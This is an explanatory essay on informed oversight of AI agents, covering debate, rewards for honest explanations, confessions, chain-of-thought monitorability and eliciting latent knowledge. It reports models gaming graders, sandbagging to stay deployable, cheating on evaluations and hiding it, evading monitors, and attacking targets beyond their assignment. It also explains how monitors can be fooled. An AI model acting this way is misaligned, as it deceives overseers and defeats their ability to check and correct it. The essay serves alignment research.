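Another commenter asked what would happen if the human judge had a consistent bias, since the prover could steer each debate towards claims where the bias helped it. Irving agreed that this could make the method fail. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists good human input and a solution to obfuscated arguments as separate requirements.

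*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) describes an early, unsuccessful attempt to train the two systems. Both started from a language model with about a billion parameters. The experiment used questions about long passages of text, with larger models in place of the human judge. The trained systems exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative play, even though the researchers had trained the estimator on the correct answers to individual subclaims, which a real overseer would often lack. Guan and Hou argue that the small scale does not fully explain the failure. But a model this small probably could not answer all the subclaims correctly, so the experiment is better evidence that training is difficult than that the theorem would fail for more capable systems.

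The theorem also assumes part of what informed oversight is supposed to provide. In the proof, the estimator can use the prover's abilities at every step of its calculation. A commenter asked what would happen if the prover knew where the error was and the estimator did not. Irving replied that the two should be the same model or similar ones, and that the estimator should be able to see the prover's thoughts or context. A stronger or very different prover could make arguments that the estimator could not answer.

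An amplified overseer only partly meets this requirement, because agent *n*+1 may have learned something in the latest round of training that the copies of agent *n* do not know. Even an identical copy of the agent would not know which book to open without seeing the agent's search.

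## Rewarding the agent for honest explanations

An agent that has copied an essay already has the information about which book it used, so the easiest way to inform the overseer is to have the agent name the book. In 2016, Christiano considered training the agent to give an explanation *z* along with its output *y*. The overseer reads both and gives a score, B(*x*, *y*, *z*). For the essay, *z* might be a list of the sources the agent used.

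If training rewards only the score, the agent will write whatever explanation raises it. It will list sources that make the essay look well researched and leave out the book it copied. The proposal therefore adds a second reward, Info(*x*, *y*, *z*), for how much the explanation helps the overseer judge the output. Training then maximises

B(*x*, *y*, *z*) + λ·Info(*x*, *y*, *z*),

where the weight λ sets how much information counts compared with the score.

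### Why no single weight works

Suppose that disclosing a flaw would lower the agent's score by *D* and earn it *I* for information. The agent gains from disclosing it only if λ*I* is greater than *D*, so if λ is small, it will leave out the damaging facts. If λ is large, it will disclose them, but it will also gain by choosing outputs with many flaws, because a good essay gives it little to disclose and therefore earns it little for information.

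The essay example shows both failures. Info is the amount by which the explanation changes the overseer's score. An original essay scores 0.6, or 0.7 if the agent lists its sources and the overseer can see the care behind it. A copied essay scores 0.9, or 0 if the overseer knows it was copied.

| | B | Info | Total if λ = 0.5 | Total if λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no sources listed | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
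| Original, sources listed | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
| Copy, no sources listed | 0.9 | 0 | **0.9** | 0.9 |
| Copy, sources listed | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 | **1.8** |

At λ = 0.5 the agent copies and hides the copying, and at λ = 2 it copies and admits it. No value in between produces an original essay, because the original with sources scores higher than the hidden copy only if λ is above 2, and higher than the admitted copy only if λ is below 0.875.

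With a different measure of information, some values of λ could work. If listing the sources of an original essay earned 0.4, perhaps because it settled a doubt the overseer had, any λ between 0.5 and 1.4 would lead the agent to write the original essay. But developers would have to find this range without knowing what flaws the agent can hide, and the same λ would have to suit every task. In his comment on jessicat's entry, Christiano makes a similar objection to another scheme for drawing out arguments against an output. He writes that if the agent also picks the action, it will pick actions that are rich in information.

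### Separating the explanation from the choice of output

The conflict arises because one reward governs both what the agent does and what it discloses. Developers could instead train a separate model, C, to explain the agent's outputs, and reward C only for the information it provides. C doesn't choose the essay, and its reward doesn't fall when the essay gets a low score, so it has no incentive to hide a flaw or create one.

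However, C must first find out what the agent knows, and the reward gives it a reason to look for the copied book but no better way of finding it. If C sees only the essay, it must search the same million books as the overseer. If it can also inspect the agent's weights and activations, it has to interpret them, and it may find the agent as opaque as the overseer does.

Christiano also considered keeping a single agent and splitting its training, so that only the score shapes *y* and only the information reward shapes *z*. In a standard form of reinforcement learning, each update to the agent's parameters is proportional to

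(∇ log *p*(*y* | *x*) + ∇ log *p*(*z* | *x*, *y*)) × (B + λ·Info).

Here *p*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the agent gives output *y*, and *p*(*z* | *x*, *y*) is the probability that it then gives explanation *z*. The symbol ∇ marks the change in the parameters that would make each of them more likely. Multiplying out the brackets gives four terms. Dropping the two that reward the output for information and the explanation for the score leaves

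∇ log *p*(*y* | *x*) × B + λ·∇ log *p*(*z* | *x*, *y*) × Info.

In theory, this fixes the essay example. When the agent has copied, training favours listing the sources, because the list earns 0.9 for information and the lost score no longer counts against the explanation. Once the agent reliably lists its sources, training favours original essays, because they score 0.7 and copied ones score 0.

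Christiano doubted, with good reason, that the split would work. The overseer still reads the explanation before scoring the essay, so training still rewards any essay whose flaw the explanation doesn't reveal. For example, the agent might reuse passages that it absorbed in training and can no longer trace to a book. Its list of sources would then be honest but wouldn't reveal the copying. The same parameters also produce both the essay and the explanation, so training for a higher essay score could erode the knowledge that the explanation depends on. Training may also never converge, because the updates no longer increase any single quantity. The agent could keep finding new ways to hide flaws as it learns to explain the old ones.

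### Explanations that pay only once

Another approach keeps the combined reward but lets the overseer learn from each explanation. In Saunders's version, from *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, the overseer uses what it has learned from all the earlier explanations to score the output before reading the new one. It then reads the new explanation and rewards only information it could not have worked out itself.

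The first time the agent copies an essay in a certain way, it receives the 0.9 for the essay and full credit for revealing the trick. The next time, the overseer recognises the trick and gives the essay 0, and the explanation earns nothing because it isn't new, so the agent does better by writing an original essay. The agent also has no reason to save the trick for later, because each essay is a separate episode and training gives it no credit for other episodes.

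How well this reward works depends on how much the overseer can learn from one explanation. If the agent only names the book it copied, the overseer can rule out one book out of a million, and the agent can copy from another. It would help much more if the agent explained how it chooses and disguises passages, since the overseer could then recognise copies from any book.

Saunders points out that the agent would be hard to train, because it is rewarded only once for each kind of explanation. The agent might also learn to carry out a deception long before it learned to explain it, and in the meantime the overseer would have no sign that anything was wrong. Some deceptions may have no general explanation. Each new trick also does its full harm once under this scheme, which is tolerable for a copied essay but not for an attack that disables a network's security logs.

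Saunders also designed a small experiment to test whether an agent would choose to be open. In his *Proposal for an Implementable Toy Model of Informed Oversight*, the agent has to alter some data so that nobody can recover a sensitive fact from it, while changing the rest as little as possible. An overseer tries to predict the fact, and the agent gets more reward when the overseer fails. The agent also has the conflicting goal of hiding the fact in the data in a form that its own network can read. That network would fully explain the deception, because the overseer could run it and recover the fact. The agent gives the overseer a copy of the network but chooses how much random noise to add first, so the amount of noise measures how dishonest it is. Saunders expected the agent to find codes that it could read and the overseer couldn't, but he offered the test only as a proposal.

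### Flaws that models detect but do not state

All of these schemes assume that the agent can put what it knows into words. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) ran an early test of this assumption in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, where they trained language models to criticise summaries of short texts. They trained each model both to write summaries and to critique them, so that the critic would know about any mistake the summariser knew about. This avoids the need for a separate explainer to discover what the agent knows.

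Reviewers who saw eight of the critiques for each summary found about 50% more flaws than reviewers who worked alone. When the writer of a summary had planted a flaw to mislead, reviewers found it 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% without them.

The models could also answer yes or no when asked whether a summary had a flaw, and the researchers used this to look for knowledge that the critiques left out. They compared two methods of choosing between two answers to the same question. One used the model's estimate of how likely each answer was to have a flaw. The other used the model's critiques, with people judging how serious each criticism was. If the estimates pick better answers than the critiques do, the model can detect flaws that it does not state.

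Saunders and colleagues found such a gap for summaries, about as wide in larger models as in smaller ones. They also found one in a logic puzzle that asks for true and false values meeting a list of conditions. The model can show that an answer to this puzzle is wrong by naming a single condition the answer fails to meet, so the gap cannot be due to the length of the proof. On six-digit addition and reading-comprehension questions, the critiques did better than the estimates.

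Part of the gap may be harmless, because a model might guess from a writer's careless style that the summary has a flaw without knowing what the flaw is. These models were also far weaker than current ones, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about today's systems. The result still matters because some of the models' knowledge failed to reach the overseer even though they had no incentive to conceal it, having learned by imitating critiques that people had written. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that their approach does not address problems that a model cannot put into words.

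### Confessions

In December 2025, OpenAI published an experiment that rewards the answer and the explanation separately, as Christiano had suggested. Manas Joglekar and colleagues trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking, a model that reasons before it answers, to write a second output that they call a confession. According to OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), the model first answers the user as usual, then receives a message asking for a report on that answer. The report lists every explicit or implied instruction the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgements.

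Another model scores the confession for completeness and accuracy, and this score never affects the reward for the answer. A model that cheats on a test and admits it therefore keeps the reward for cheating and earns a second reward for the admission. In one example, a user wanted a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model failed to do this but wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, which could fool a grader that did not count the words. In its confession, the model reported that it had not met the requirement.

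OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all responses, so it partly reflects how often the model misbehaved. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a report by DeepLearning.AI, states that the model confessed to at least half of its misbehaviour in 11 of 12 evaluations. The report also covers five tests for hallucination, in which a model makes up facts. The model hallucinated and admitted it in 39.2% of responses and hallucinated without admitting it in 2.9%, so it left about 7% of its hallucinations unconfessed. In another 11% of responses, or about a fifth of the answers without hallucinations, it confessed to a hallucination that had not happened. These false confessions do no harm in OpenAI's design, but they would matter to an overseer who used confessions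 to score the answers.

In the experiment closest to informed oversight, a judge that was bad at counting words scored both the letters and the confessions. During training, the model learned to fool the judge about the letters, and the judge caught fewer and fewer failures. Meanwhile, the confessions became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly every failure.

### When honesty is the easier route to reward

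The judge in that experiment was no harder to fool about confessions than about letters, so something else must explain why the confessions stayed honest. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that telling the truth is usually the easiest way to earn the reward for a confession. Suppose a programming problem is so hard that a genuine attempt has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a trick has a 50% chance, so the trick earns more reward on average. Afterwards, a denial might also fool the judge half the time, but an honest confession can point to the line of code that cheats. If the judge accepts such confessions more than half the time, confessing earns more reward on average than denying.

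This argument gets weaker as flaws get harder to find. If a judge compares an essay with a thousand books out of a million, a false denial of copying will go undetected 99.9% of the time. The agent then gets more reward for honesty only if the judge accepts more than 99.9% of true confessions. Naming the book and page might be convincing enough, but it is harder to explain how a routine request disables part of a network's logs. If the judge misunderstood one such explanation in twenty, the agent would get more reward by staying silent. Confessions are therefore most reliable for flaws that the overseer had a fair chance of finding anyway. Developers could add a large penalty for any omission that the judge discovers, but rare, heavy penalties have the drawbacks already described.

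Confessions implement only part of the 2016 idea. OpenAI rewards the explanation only for honesty, and the model that writes it also wrote the answer, so it can draw on what it computed while answering. But Christiano wanted the explanation to inform the answer's score, and in OpenAI's design the judge that scores the answer never sees the confession. The copied essay still receives 0.9, and training still makes copying more likely. The agent no longer gains by choosing outputs it cannot explain, but only because the explanation no longer affects the output's reward. OpenAI accordingly describes confessions as a way to reveal bad behaviour, not prevent it. Developers could use them to correct the scoring of later tasks, which would resemble Saunders's overseer that learns from each explanation.

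It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from greater honesty. Barak and colleagues compared confessions from before and after training. When the model had misbehaved, the trained version was more likely to state plainly that it had failed an objective, while the untrained version more often said it wasn't sure. One critic replied that the untrained model had rarely seemed to hide anything, so the training may only have made the reports more thorough. A better test would start with a model that lies in its confessions.

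Results got worse on one evaluation, in which developers tell the model that they will not deploy it if it scores above 50%. A model can therefore stay eligible for deployment by giving wrong answers on purpose. In most of the failed confessions, the trained model reported submitting wrong answers but not that it had done so to stay under the limit. An overseer needs to know the reason, because a model that gets questions wrong on purpose calls for a very different response from one that can't answer them.

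Barak and colleagues also note that, because the report has a fixed form, a model may answer every question honestly and still leave out something nobody thought to ask about. But confessions worked even when the model wrote no chain of thought, so they may remain useful if written reasoning becomes harder to read.

### Replications and extensions

An independent researcher repeated the word-count experiment on a much smaller, eight-billion-parameter model. Its confessions became more honest over 100 steps of training. They stayed honest when the instructions warned that failed answers would count against the model, but when the instructions told it to claim full success regardless of the truth, it confessed to only about 3% of its failures. This was an easier test than OpenAI's, because the researcher checked the confessions against true word counts instead of relying on a judge that could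 be wrong.

Asking a model whether it cheated is much less reliable. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported on five leading models after putting each through 475 cybersecurity test runs. According to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026), all five cheated, for instance by looking up answers online or attacking systems unrelated to the task. When the testers asked, the models both named what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time. NDTV's *Leading AI Models Cheat But Don't See It As Wrongdoing* adds that the models often admitted the act but did not call it wrong. Informed oversight depends more on the admission than on the moral judgement, so the "less than half" figure may make the models look less informative than they were. However, the institute also found that they did not reliably report cheating.

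Training on small admissions can carry over to larger ones. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li and colleagues (2026) taught models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions, then gave them hidden objectives and interrogated them. The researchers could use the answers to identify almost perfectly which models had a hidden objective, with an F1 score of 0.98. (F1 combines the share of hidden objectives found with the share of accusations that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.) Models without the training lied and scored 0. The trained models also revealed between 28% and 100% of the details. However, the models were given their objectives in written instructions and told not to disclose them. As *Spilling the Beans* acknowledges, the result might not extend to objectives that a model acquires in training, and the method works only if the model can put its objective into words.

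*Split Personality Training* (2026) returns to the idea of a separate explainer but gives it the agent's own knowledge. The explainer consists of the agent's weights plus a small set of extra ones, which are switched off while the agent writes its answer. Training the explainer changes only the extra weights, so it cannot affect the answers. In OpenAI's method, training on answers and training on explanations change the same weights. Further training of the agent could still affect the explanations in *Split Personality Training*, because the explainer relies on the agent's weights.

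Separate rewards may also produce honesty that depends on the reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compared versions of an OpenAI model from early and late in its reinforcement learning. The researchers made some copies of each version believe that the grader rewarded finishing the task while the company's leadership demanded honesty, and made other copies believe the reverse. The beliefs made little difference to the early version. The late version was much more willing to deceive when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and it broke its promises only 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. This is encouraging for confessions, where the grader does reward honesty, but such a model might stop confessing if it concluded that nobody was grading its report.

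The remaining step is to let the explanation lower the answer's score, as Christiano originally proposed. *HACKTRACE* (2026) tried this with programming tasks, using the model's self-reports to reduce the reward for its code. Late in training, 1.6% of the solutions that passed the tests were cheating, compared with 0.1% when the penalty came from a separately trained detector. When the researchers added problems with conflicting tests, the self-report penalty kept cheating to 0.7%, about as low as the detectors did, but only 16.4% of attempts passed honestly, compared with about 20% for the detectors. In the longer runs, the model stopped submitting code, probably because the self-reports also flagged honest code and the penalty was larger than the reward for passing.

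## Reading the agent's written reasoning

Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they answer, and this text helps produce the answer, unlike a confession, which the model writes afterward. In a long multiplication, for example, the model writes down each partial result and uses it in the next step. If an agent that copied an essay had first written that it would adapt a chapter from a certain book, the overseer could check that book instead of searching a million. How much this helps informed oversight depends on how much of what the agent knows appears in the text.

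### How often the text mentions what mattered

One way to find out is to give a model a piece of information that affects its answer, then check whether the model mentions it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models this way, using misleading hints. In 10,506 cases, a hint influenced the model's answer. The model acknowledged the hint only in its reasoning in 55.4% of these cases, in both its reasoning and its answer in 32.3%, only in its answer in 0.5%, and nowhere in 11.8%.

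| What the overseer reads | Cases in which it sees the hint acknowledged |
|---|---|
| The answer | 32.8% |
| The reasoning | 87.7% |
| Both | 88.2% |

Access to the reasoning therefore makes a large difference, though how large depends on the model and the type of hint. For some combinations, more than 90% of the time, the model acknowledged the hint only in its reasoning. But a hint is a simple test because it is a short piece of text given to the model. An agent may be unable to describe the faint patterns it learned in training.

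Checking only whether a model mentions a hint can also make its reasoning look less informative than it is. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a conference paper by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, who showed that a hint can shape the written steps even when the model doesn't mention it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the mention test counted as faithful under other measures. An overseer might notice that such steps lean towards a particular answer, but would still have to work out why.

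Models also fail to mention errors in their reasoning that they seem able to recognise. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) collected answers in which a model had taken a plainly illogical step without comment, then showed each model its own reasoning in a separate session and asked it to classify the steps. People had verified errors in 13 answers from Claude 3.7 Sonnet without its extended reasoning mode, and the model found a clearly illogical step in all 13. DeepSeek R1 did so in both of its answers, and Qwen 72B, an older model, in 3 of 10.

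The paper concludes that the strongest models were aware of their errors. The 13 out of 13 result is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because Claude also flagged a step in 40 of the 56 answers without a verified error. A model that flags most answers will catch most errors whether or not it noticed them while writing. The overseer could still try having a fresh copy of the agent criticise the reasoning.

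### What an overseer needs from the text

Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects the reasoning the model actually used. Oversight instead requires monitorability, which *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang et al., 2026) defines as whether a monitor can predict some property of the agent's behaviour, such as whether it is cheating, from the agent's reasoning. Prediction can fail because the agent left out the relevant information or because the monitor cannot understand what the agent wrote.

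Their example is an agent that multiplies two long numbers without writing that 2 × 2 = 4. The text is not completely faithful, but a monitor that can supply this fact can still follow the calculation. Omissions matter only when the monitor cannot fill them in. In the plagiarism case, the agent can leave out the rules of grammar without misleading the overseer, but not the name of the book.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) narrows the requirement further. Whenever a model succeeds at a harmful action that requires reasoning, its written reasoning must contain the incriminating part in a form a monitor can read. This condition doesn't cover actions that take no reasoning, or a model that plans a safe response and then gives a harmful one. Researchers have to test for the second case separately.

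Guan and colleagues measure monitorability partly by intervention. They run the same problem 30 times with a change, such as an added hint, and 30 times without it. Suppose a model gives the hinted answer in 18 runs with the hint and 6 runs without it. The effect of the hint is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, so the hint accounts for about two-thirds of those 18 answers. The monitor has something to detect only if the effect is above zero.

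With so few runs, chance alone can produce an apparent effect. Even when a change has no real effect, the estimate comes out above zero about half the time. This misled OpenAI in a test of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it could. Monitorability seemed to fall late in a training run, but the model had mostly stopped sandbagging, and the monitor was being marked down for missing sandbagging that hadn't happened. Guan and colleagues now use 60% of the runs to decide whether a problem shows a real effect and the other 40% to score the monitor. After about step 600, too few problems qualified for them to report a result.

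An overseer can also do worse with the reasoning than without it. In a simulated security exercise by the UK's AI Security Institute, one OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, reviewed records of violations by another, GPT-6 Astra. Exame reports that the reviewer missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. OpenAI's system card, the safety report that accompanies a model, gives neither the number of records nor an explanation. The reasoning may have contained plausible excuses for actions the reviewer would otherwise have questioned.

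The institute warned that models from the same family may share blind spots, but OpenAI had temporarily asked it to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models. An amplified overseer would have a similar problem, since copies of the previous agent might understand the new agent's reasoning well but find the same bad arguments convincing.

The comparison shows that an overseer can see more of the agent's reasoning without being better informed. In Christiano's terms, an overseer does not come to dominate the agent's beliefs by reading an excuse and believing it. But a single comparison of unknown size does not show that overseers should ignore the reasoning. OpenAI already uses written reasoning to detect reward hacking in its leading models and in the agents its staff use.

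### Keeping the reasoning away from graders

Rewarding a model for reasoning that looks acceptable can make that reasoning less revealing. OpenAI therefore tries to avoid putting strong training pressure on the chain of thought. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the company's September 2026 guidelines for reinforcement learning recommend hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders. The graders should still penalise models that exploit the test environment, but they have to detect this from the models' actions. The guidelines also call for live monitoring, separate from the graders, that can alert a person and pause a run.

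The separation is awkward for informed oversight because Christiano's overseer is also the grader. If the overseer does not read the agent's reasoning, the copied essay still gets 0.9. If it reads there that the agent copied a book and gives the essay 0, the agent's reward depends on what it wrote in its reasoning, which is the pressure developers want to avoid. The reasoning is most useful when the overseer sets the score, but using it then risks making it less useful.

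Developers can get some of the benefit indirectly. If a monitor finds from the reasoning that agents are copying from a particular set of books, the developers could add those books to the grader's plagiarism check, much as Saunders's overseer learns from earlier explanations. This works only for flaws that a grader can recognise in the output once told what to look for. Some of the pressure also remains, because developers who keep changing the training until the reasoning looks clean are selecting for clean-looking reasoning, though much more weakly than a grader that scores every answer.

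It is unclear how much pressure on the reasoning does damage. OpenAI discovered that graders had accidentally seen the reasoning during some of its recent models' training, and its analysis found no clear loss of monitorability. Redwood Research, an outside AI safety group, mostly agreed with that analysis in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. So limited exposure may be tolerable. But subtle effects would be hard to measure, and an overseer that scored every action by its reasoning would apply far more pressure than these accidents did.

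Training might also make reasoning easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) proposes a further stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. This is measured by mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The reward uses no monitor and no labels for good or bad behaviour, so the model isn't trained to satisfy a judge. Bakker and Anwar tried it on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable, in one case through training against a monitor, and monitorability improved in all three.

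Reading the agent's written reasoning might not expose a copied essay, because the chain of thought could contain a full draft without showing where it came from. The method would help more when the agent's private knowledge changes what it does, as when a network guard chooses one request over another because of a fault in the logging software.

### Astra and the recent decline

In March 2026, an OpenAI article could still carry the title *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*. A model that cannot shape its reasoning text on demand would find it hard to keep something out of it. Six months later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which can do this much more often. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* gives the results of a test with more than 13,000 tasks, in which the researchers told each model to alter its reasoning in some way. For reasoning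 of 750 to 1,250 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words), the models complied at these rates:

| Model | Followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra acknowledges that the model is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could sandbag on evaluations undetected and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks that OpenAI's internal monitors missed. According to Financial Express, some of the successful simulated attacks contained no reasoning text, only actions. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking reasoning, and infers that the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

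These tests measure what Astra can do when someone tells it to evade monitors, and it may rarely do so otherwise. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol did. But as the commentary *Astra is hard to monitor* points out, key evidence for Astra's alignment comes from monitoring. If the flags depended on the reasoning text, the two models could have misbehaved equally often and the result would be the same if the monitor caught half as large a share of Astra's misbehaviour as of Sol's. Nothing published suggests a difference that large, but the flags alone cannot rule it out.

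The same difficulty affects tests of whether a model is thinking about its graders. A revision to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) stressed that the company counts such thoughts only when the model writes them down. A later OpenAI study, described by Exame, found that six models voiced suspicion that they were being evaluated in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% in real use of the company's coding agent. A fall in these figures could mean that models had become less suspicious, or only that they mentioned their suspicions less often.

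Even so, the text can be revealing. The AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated security exercises, where it completed an attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra often recognised the task's limits in its reasoning and went past them anyway. An overseer that saw only the attack could not have told whether Astra had misunderstood the limits or ignored them.

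OpenAI expects the decline to continue. Its *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) studies two abilities that should make a model harder to monitor: solving problems without written reasoning, and controlling the reasoning it does write. Better text prediction and some changes in architecture improve the first, and reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase the second. Measuring these abilities is an imperfect substitute for measuring monitorability directly, but all of these changes are ordinary ways of making models more capable. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) also reported from its own testing that several of the properties that make systems monitorable were weakening.

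At the end of November, OpenAI proposed that the industry limit how far AI can surpass human abilities until developers have adequate safeguards. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model. One suggested measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text. The November study supports this choice by linking lower perplexity to better reasoning without writing. Under such a limit, a developer would have to accept a less capable agent to keep one it could oversee, so the limit would meet Christiano's demand for competitiveness only if rivals accepted it too.

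### What the agent has to write down

How much a model must write depends on how much it can work out in a single pass through its network. It makes one pass for each token it produces, and the network has a fixed number of layers, each of which builds on the ones before. In a standard language model, a result from the last layer can get back to the first layer only as a written token. If a task takes 60 steps that must be done in order and the model can carry out 20 in a single pass, it needs at least three passes and has to write something down at least twice between them. A later model that can carry out all 60 steps in one pass doesn't need to write anything down before answering.

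*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes models that have to write out their reasoning from those that only tend to. A model that only tends to may stop after further training or when it can detect that its reasoning is being read, but a model that needs the text to complete a task would fail without it. Most tests of faithfulness, including those that use hints, do not separate the two, because a model can use a hint to answer a simple question without writing out any reasoning. Evidence that a model usually mentions hints is therefore only weak evidence that it would still do so if it had an incentive not to.

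Some designs let a model reason at length without words by passing internal states from one step to the next. Forkast, a trade-news site, reports that Astra uses a technique called recurrent depth, which leaves a record that is harder to read. OpenAI's safety overview does not mention the technique.

An AI that manipulates share prices across many companies has to keep track of a long plan, so with current designs it would probably have to write parts of it down. An agent that searches a library for a passage to copy leaves a record of the books it opened. But an agent that absorbed the passage in training can reproduce it one word at a time without planning anything, and its written reasoning might contain only sensible notes about structure and tone.

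The network guard may be in the same position. In a single forward pass, it could recognise a pattern in the traffic and choose the request that training had rewarded. Its chain of thought might describe the request as routine maintenance that frees disk space, and that description could be true.

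## Giving the overseer access to the agent's internals

An agent that never writes down why it chose an action still has to compute the choice. When the network guard sends the request that disables the logs, the reason lies somewhere in its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or its activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input). Developers can give the overseer a complete copy of both, but the overseer then has to work out from billions of unlabelled numbers why the agent sent that one request.

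### A record of every query

Christiano's oracle model shows what access could achieve at best. Suppose the oracle logs the agent's queries and gives the log to the overseer. An agent that used the shortcut must have asked for O(*zxx*), so *z* is in the log, and the overseer can confirm with one query that *z* leads to the submitted answer. The overseer can also recognize an honest agent, because its log contains about 1,024 guesses at *y* and no shortcut query.

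Reading the log takes about as many steps as the agent took to fill it, so the computation needed for oversight stays in proportion to the computation the agent uses, and lengthening *z* no longer hides anything.

A neural network has no such log. It multiplies and adds numbers, none of which has a label such as "book consulted". A network with 80 layers that each pass on 8,000 numbers produces 640,000 numbers per token, or 1.28 billion for a 2,000-token essay. The information that a passage comes from a certain book may be spread across thousands of these numbers. jessicat points out that an overseer that can see the agent's thought processes must also understand something about the agent's mental architecture. jessicat would prefer a solution that assumes very little about that architecture.

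### Networks that are easier to follow

Developers could choose a kind of network that leaves something closer to a log. Many networks use attention, which weights each piece of the input by how much it contributes to the next step. Suppose an agent can reach the library only through an attention step over whole documents. If one novel gets 90% of the weight while the agent writes a chapter, the overseer can open that novel and compare the two. The agent could also store facts in an external memory, a table outside the network, and developers could log every entry it looked up.

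These designs show which information the agent used, but the overseer still has to judge how the agent used it. An honest essay on *Hamlet* should draw on books about *Hamlet*, so the use of those books doesn't show that an essay is dishonest. Attention weights can also mislead, since a document with a high weight may have little effect on the result. Neither design would reveal the source of a passage that the agent memorised in training. Developers could try to keep such knowledge out of the agent's weights, but this would probably make the agent less competitive, because much of current models' ability comes from what they absorbed in training.

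Christiano's counterexample to a fully general method is an agent that happens to be an obfuscated program. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that its outputs stay the same but nobody can tell from the code how it works. An obfuscated agent might contain a scrambled copy of a book and print parts of it as its own work. The overseer could follow every step and still learn no more than it would by running the program on various inputs. A smarter overseer would do little better, because good obfuscation is as hard to reverse as a one-way function.

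There is no obvious reason why gradient descent would scramble its results like this. An overseer that had watched someone write the program could also have read it before the scrambling. So the counterexample rules out a method that works on every possible agent, but a method could still work on agents whose training the overseer has observed. The counterexample also suggests that rewarding agents for passing an inspection is dangerous, since training may then favour agents that are hard to read.

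### Training a model to report what it knows

If the overseer cannot read the numbers, it could train another model to read them and answer questions. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, study this approach using the example of an AI that guards a diamond by controlling a building full of sensors and machinery. The AI's predictor takes camera footage and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted footage, and the AI searches for actions that lead to footage they like.

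Many of the action sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so people can judge them only by the footage. The search may therefore find a sequence that replaces the diamond with a fake or tampers with the camera, so that the footage still shows a diamond on its pedestal. The predictor must have represented the tampering somehow, or it could not have predicted what the camera would show afterwards.

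More cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues do not want safety to depend on adding sensors faster than the AI finds ways around them. They would rather ask the predictor whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. If the answer is no, people can reject the plan without understanding how the trick works. The question is about a physical object, so people do not have to decide what the AI is trying to do or whether it is lying.

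To get an answer, developers add a second output, called the reporter, to the predictor. The reporter shares the part of the predictor's computation that infers what is happening. Developers train it on questions that people can answer with confidence. For example, a weak AI might operate the building, so that any tampering is obvious. They hope the reporter will also answer honestly about plans that people cannot follow.

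To explain how this could go wrong, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the person each reason with a Bayes net, a network of linked quantities in which learning some values changes the probabilities of the rest. The two nets may divide up the world differently. The predictor might track what is at each point in space, while the person thinks of the diamond as being in the building, in a robber's bag or out of the country. A reporter acting as a *direct translator* finds the diamond among the predictor's points and reports which of the person's categories fits. A *human simulator* uses only the footage and the actions to work out what a person who saw them would believe.

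| What happens | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A robber visibly takes it | No | No |
| A robber leaves a fake that looks real on camera | No | Yes |

The training questions cover only cases like the first two rows, where both reporters answer correctly. The reporters therefore get the same score, and it is unclear which one gradient descent would find. Mistakes in the labels favour the human simulator. If people were fooled in 50 of 10,000 training scenes, the direct translator would disagree with 50 labels, while the human simulator would match them all. If training produced the human simulator, the AI would again have an incentive to tamper with the camera.

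An amplified overseer could label more scenes than an unaided person because it can detect more tricks. But the reporter might then learn to simulate the amplified overseer, and its answers would contain only what the overseer already believed. In the essay example, a reporter trained on copies of famous books might learn to report whether the overseer would recognise the source.

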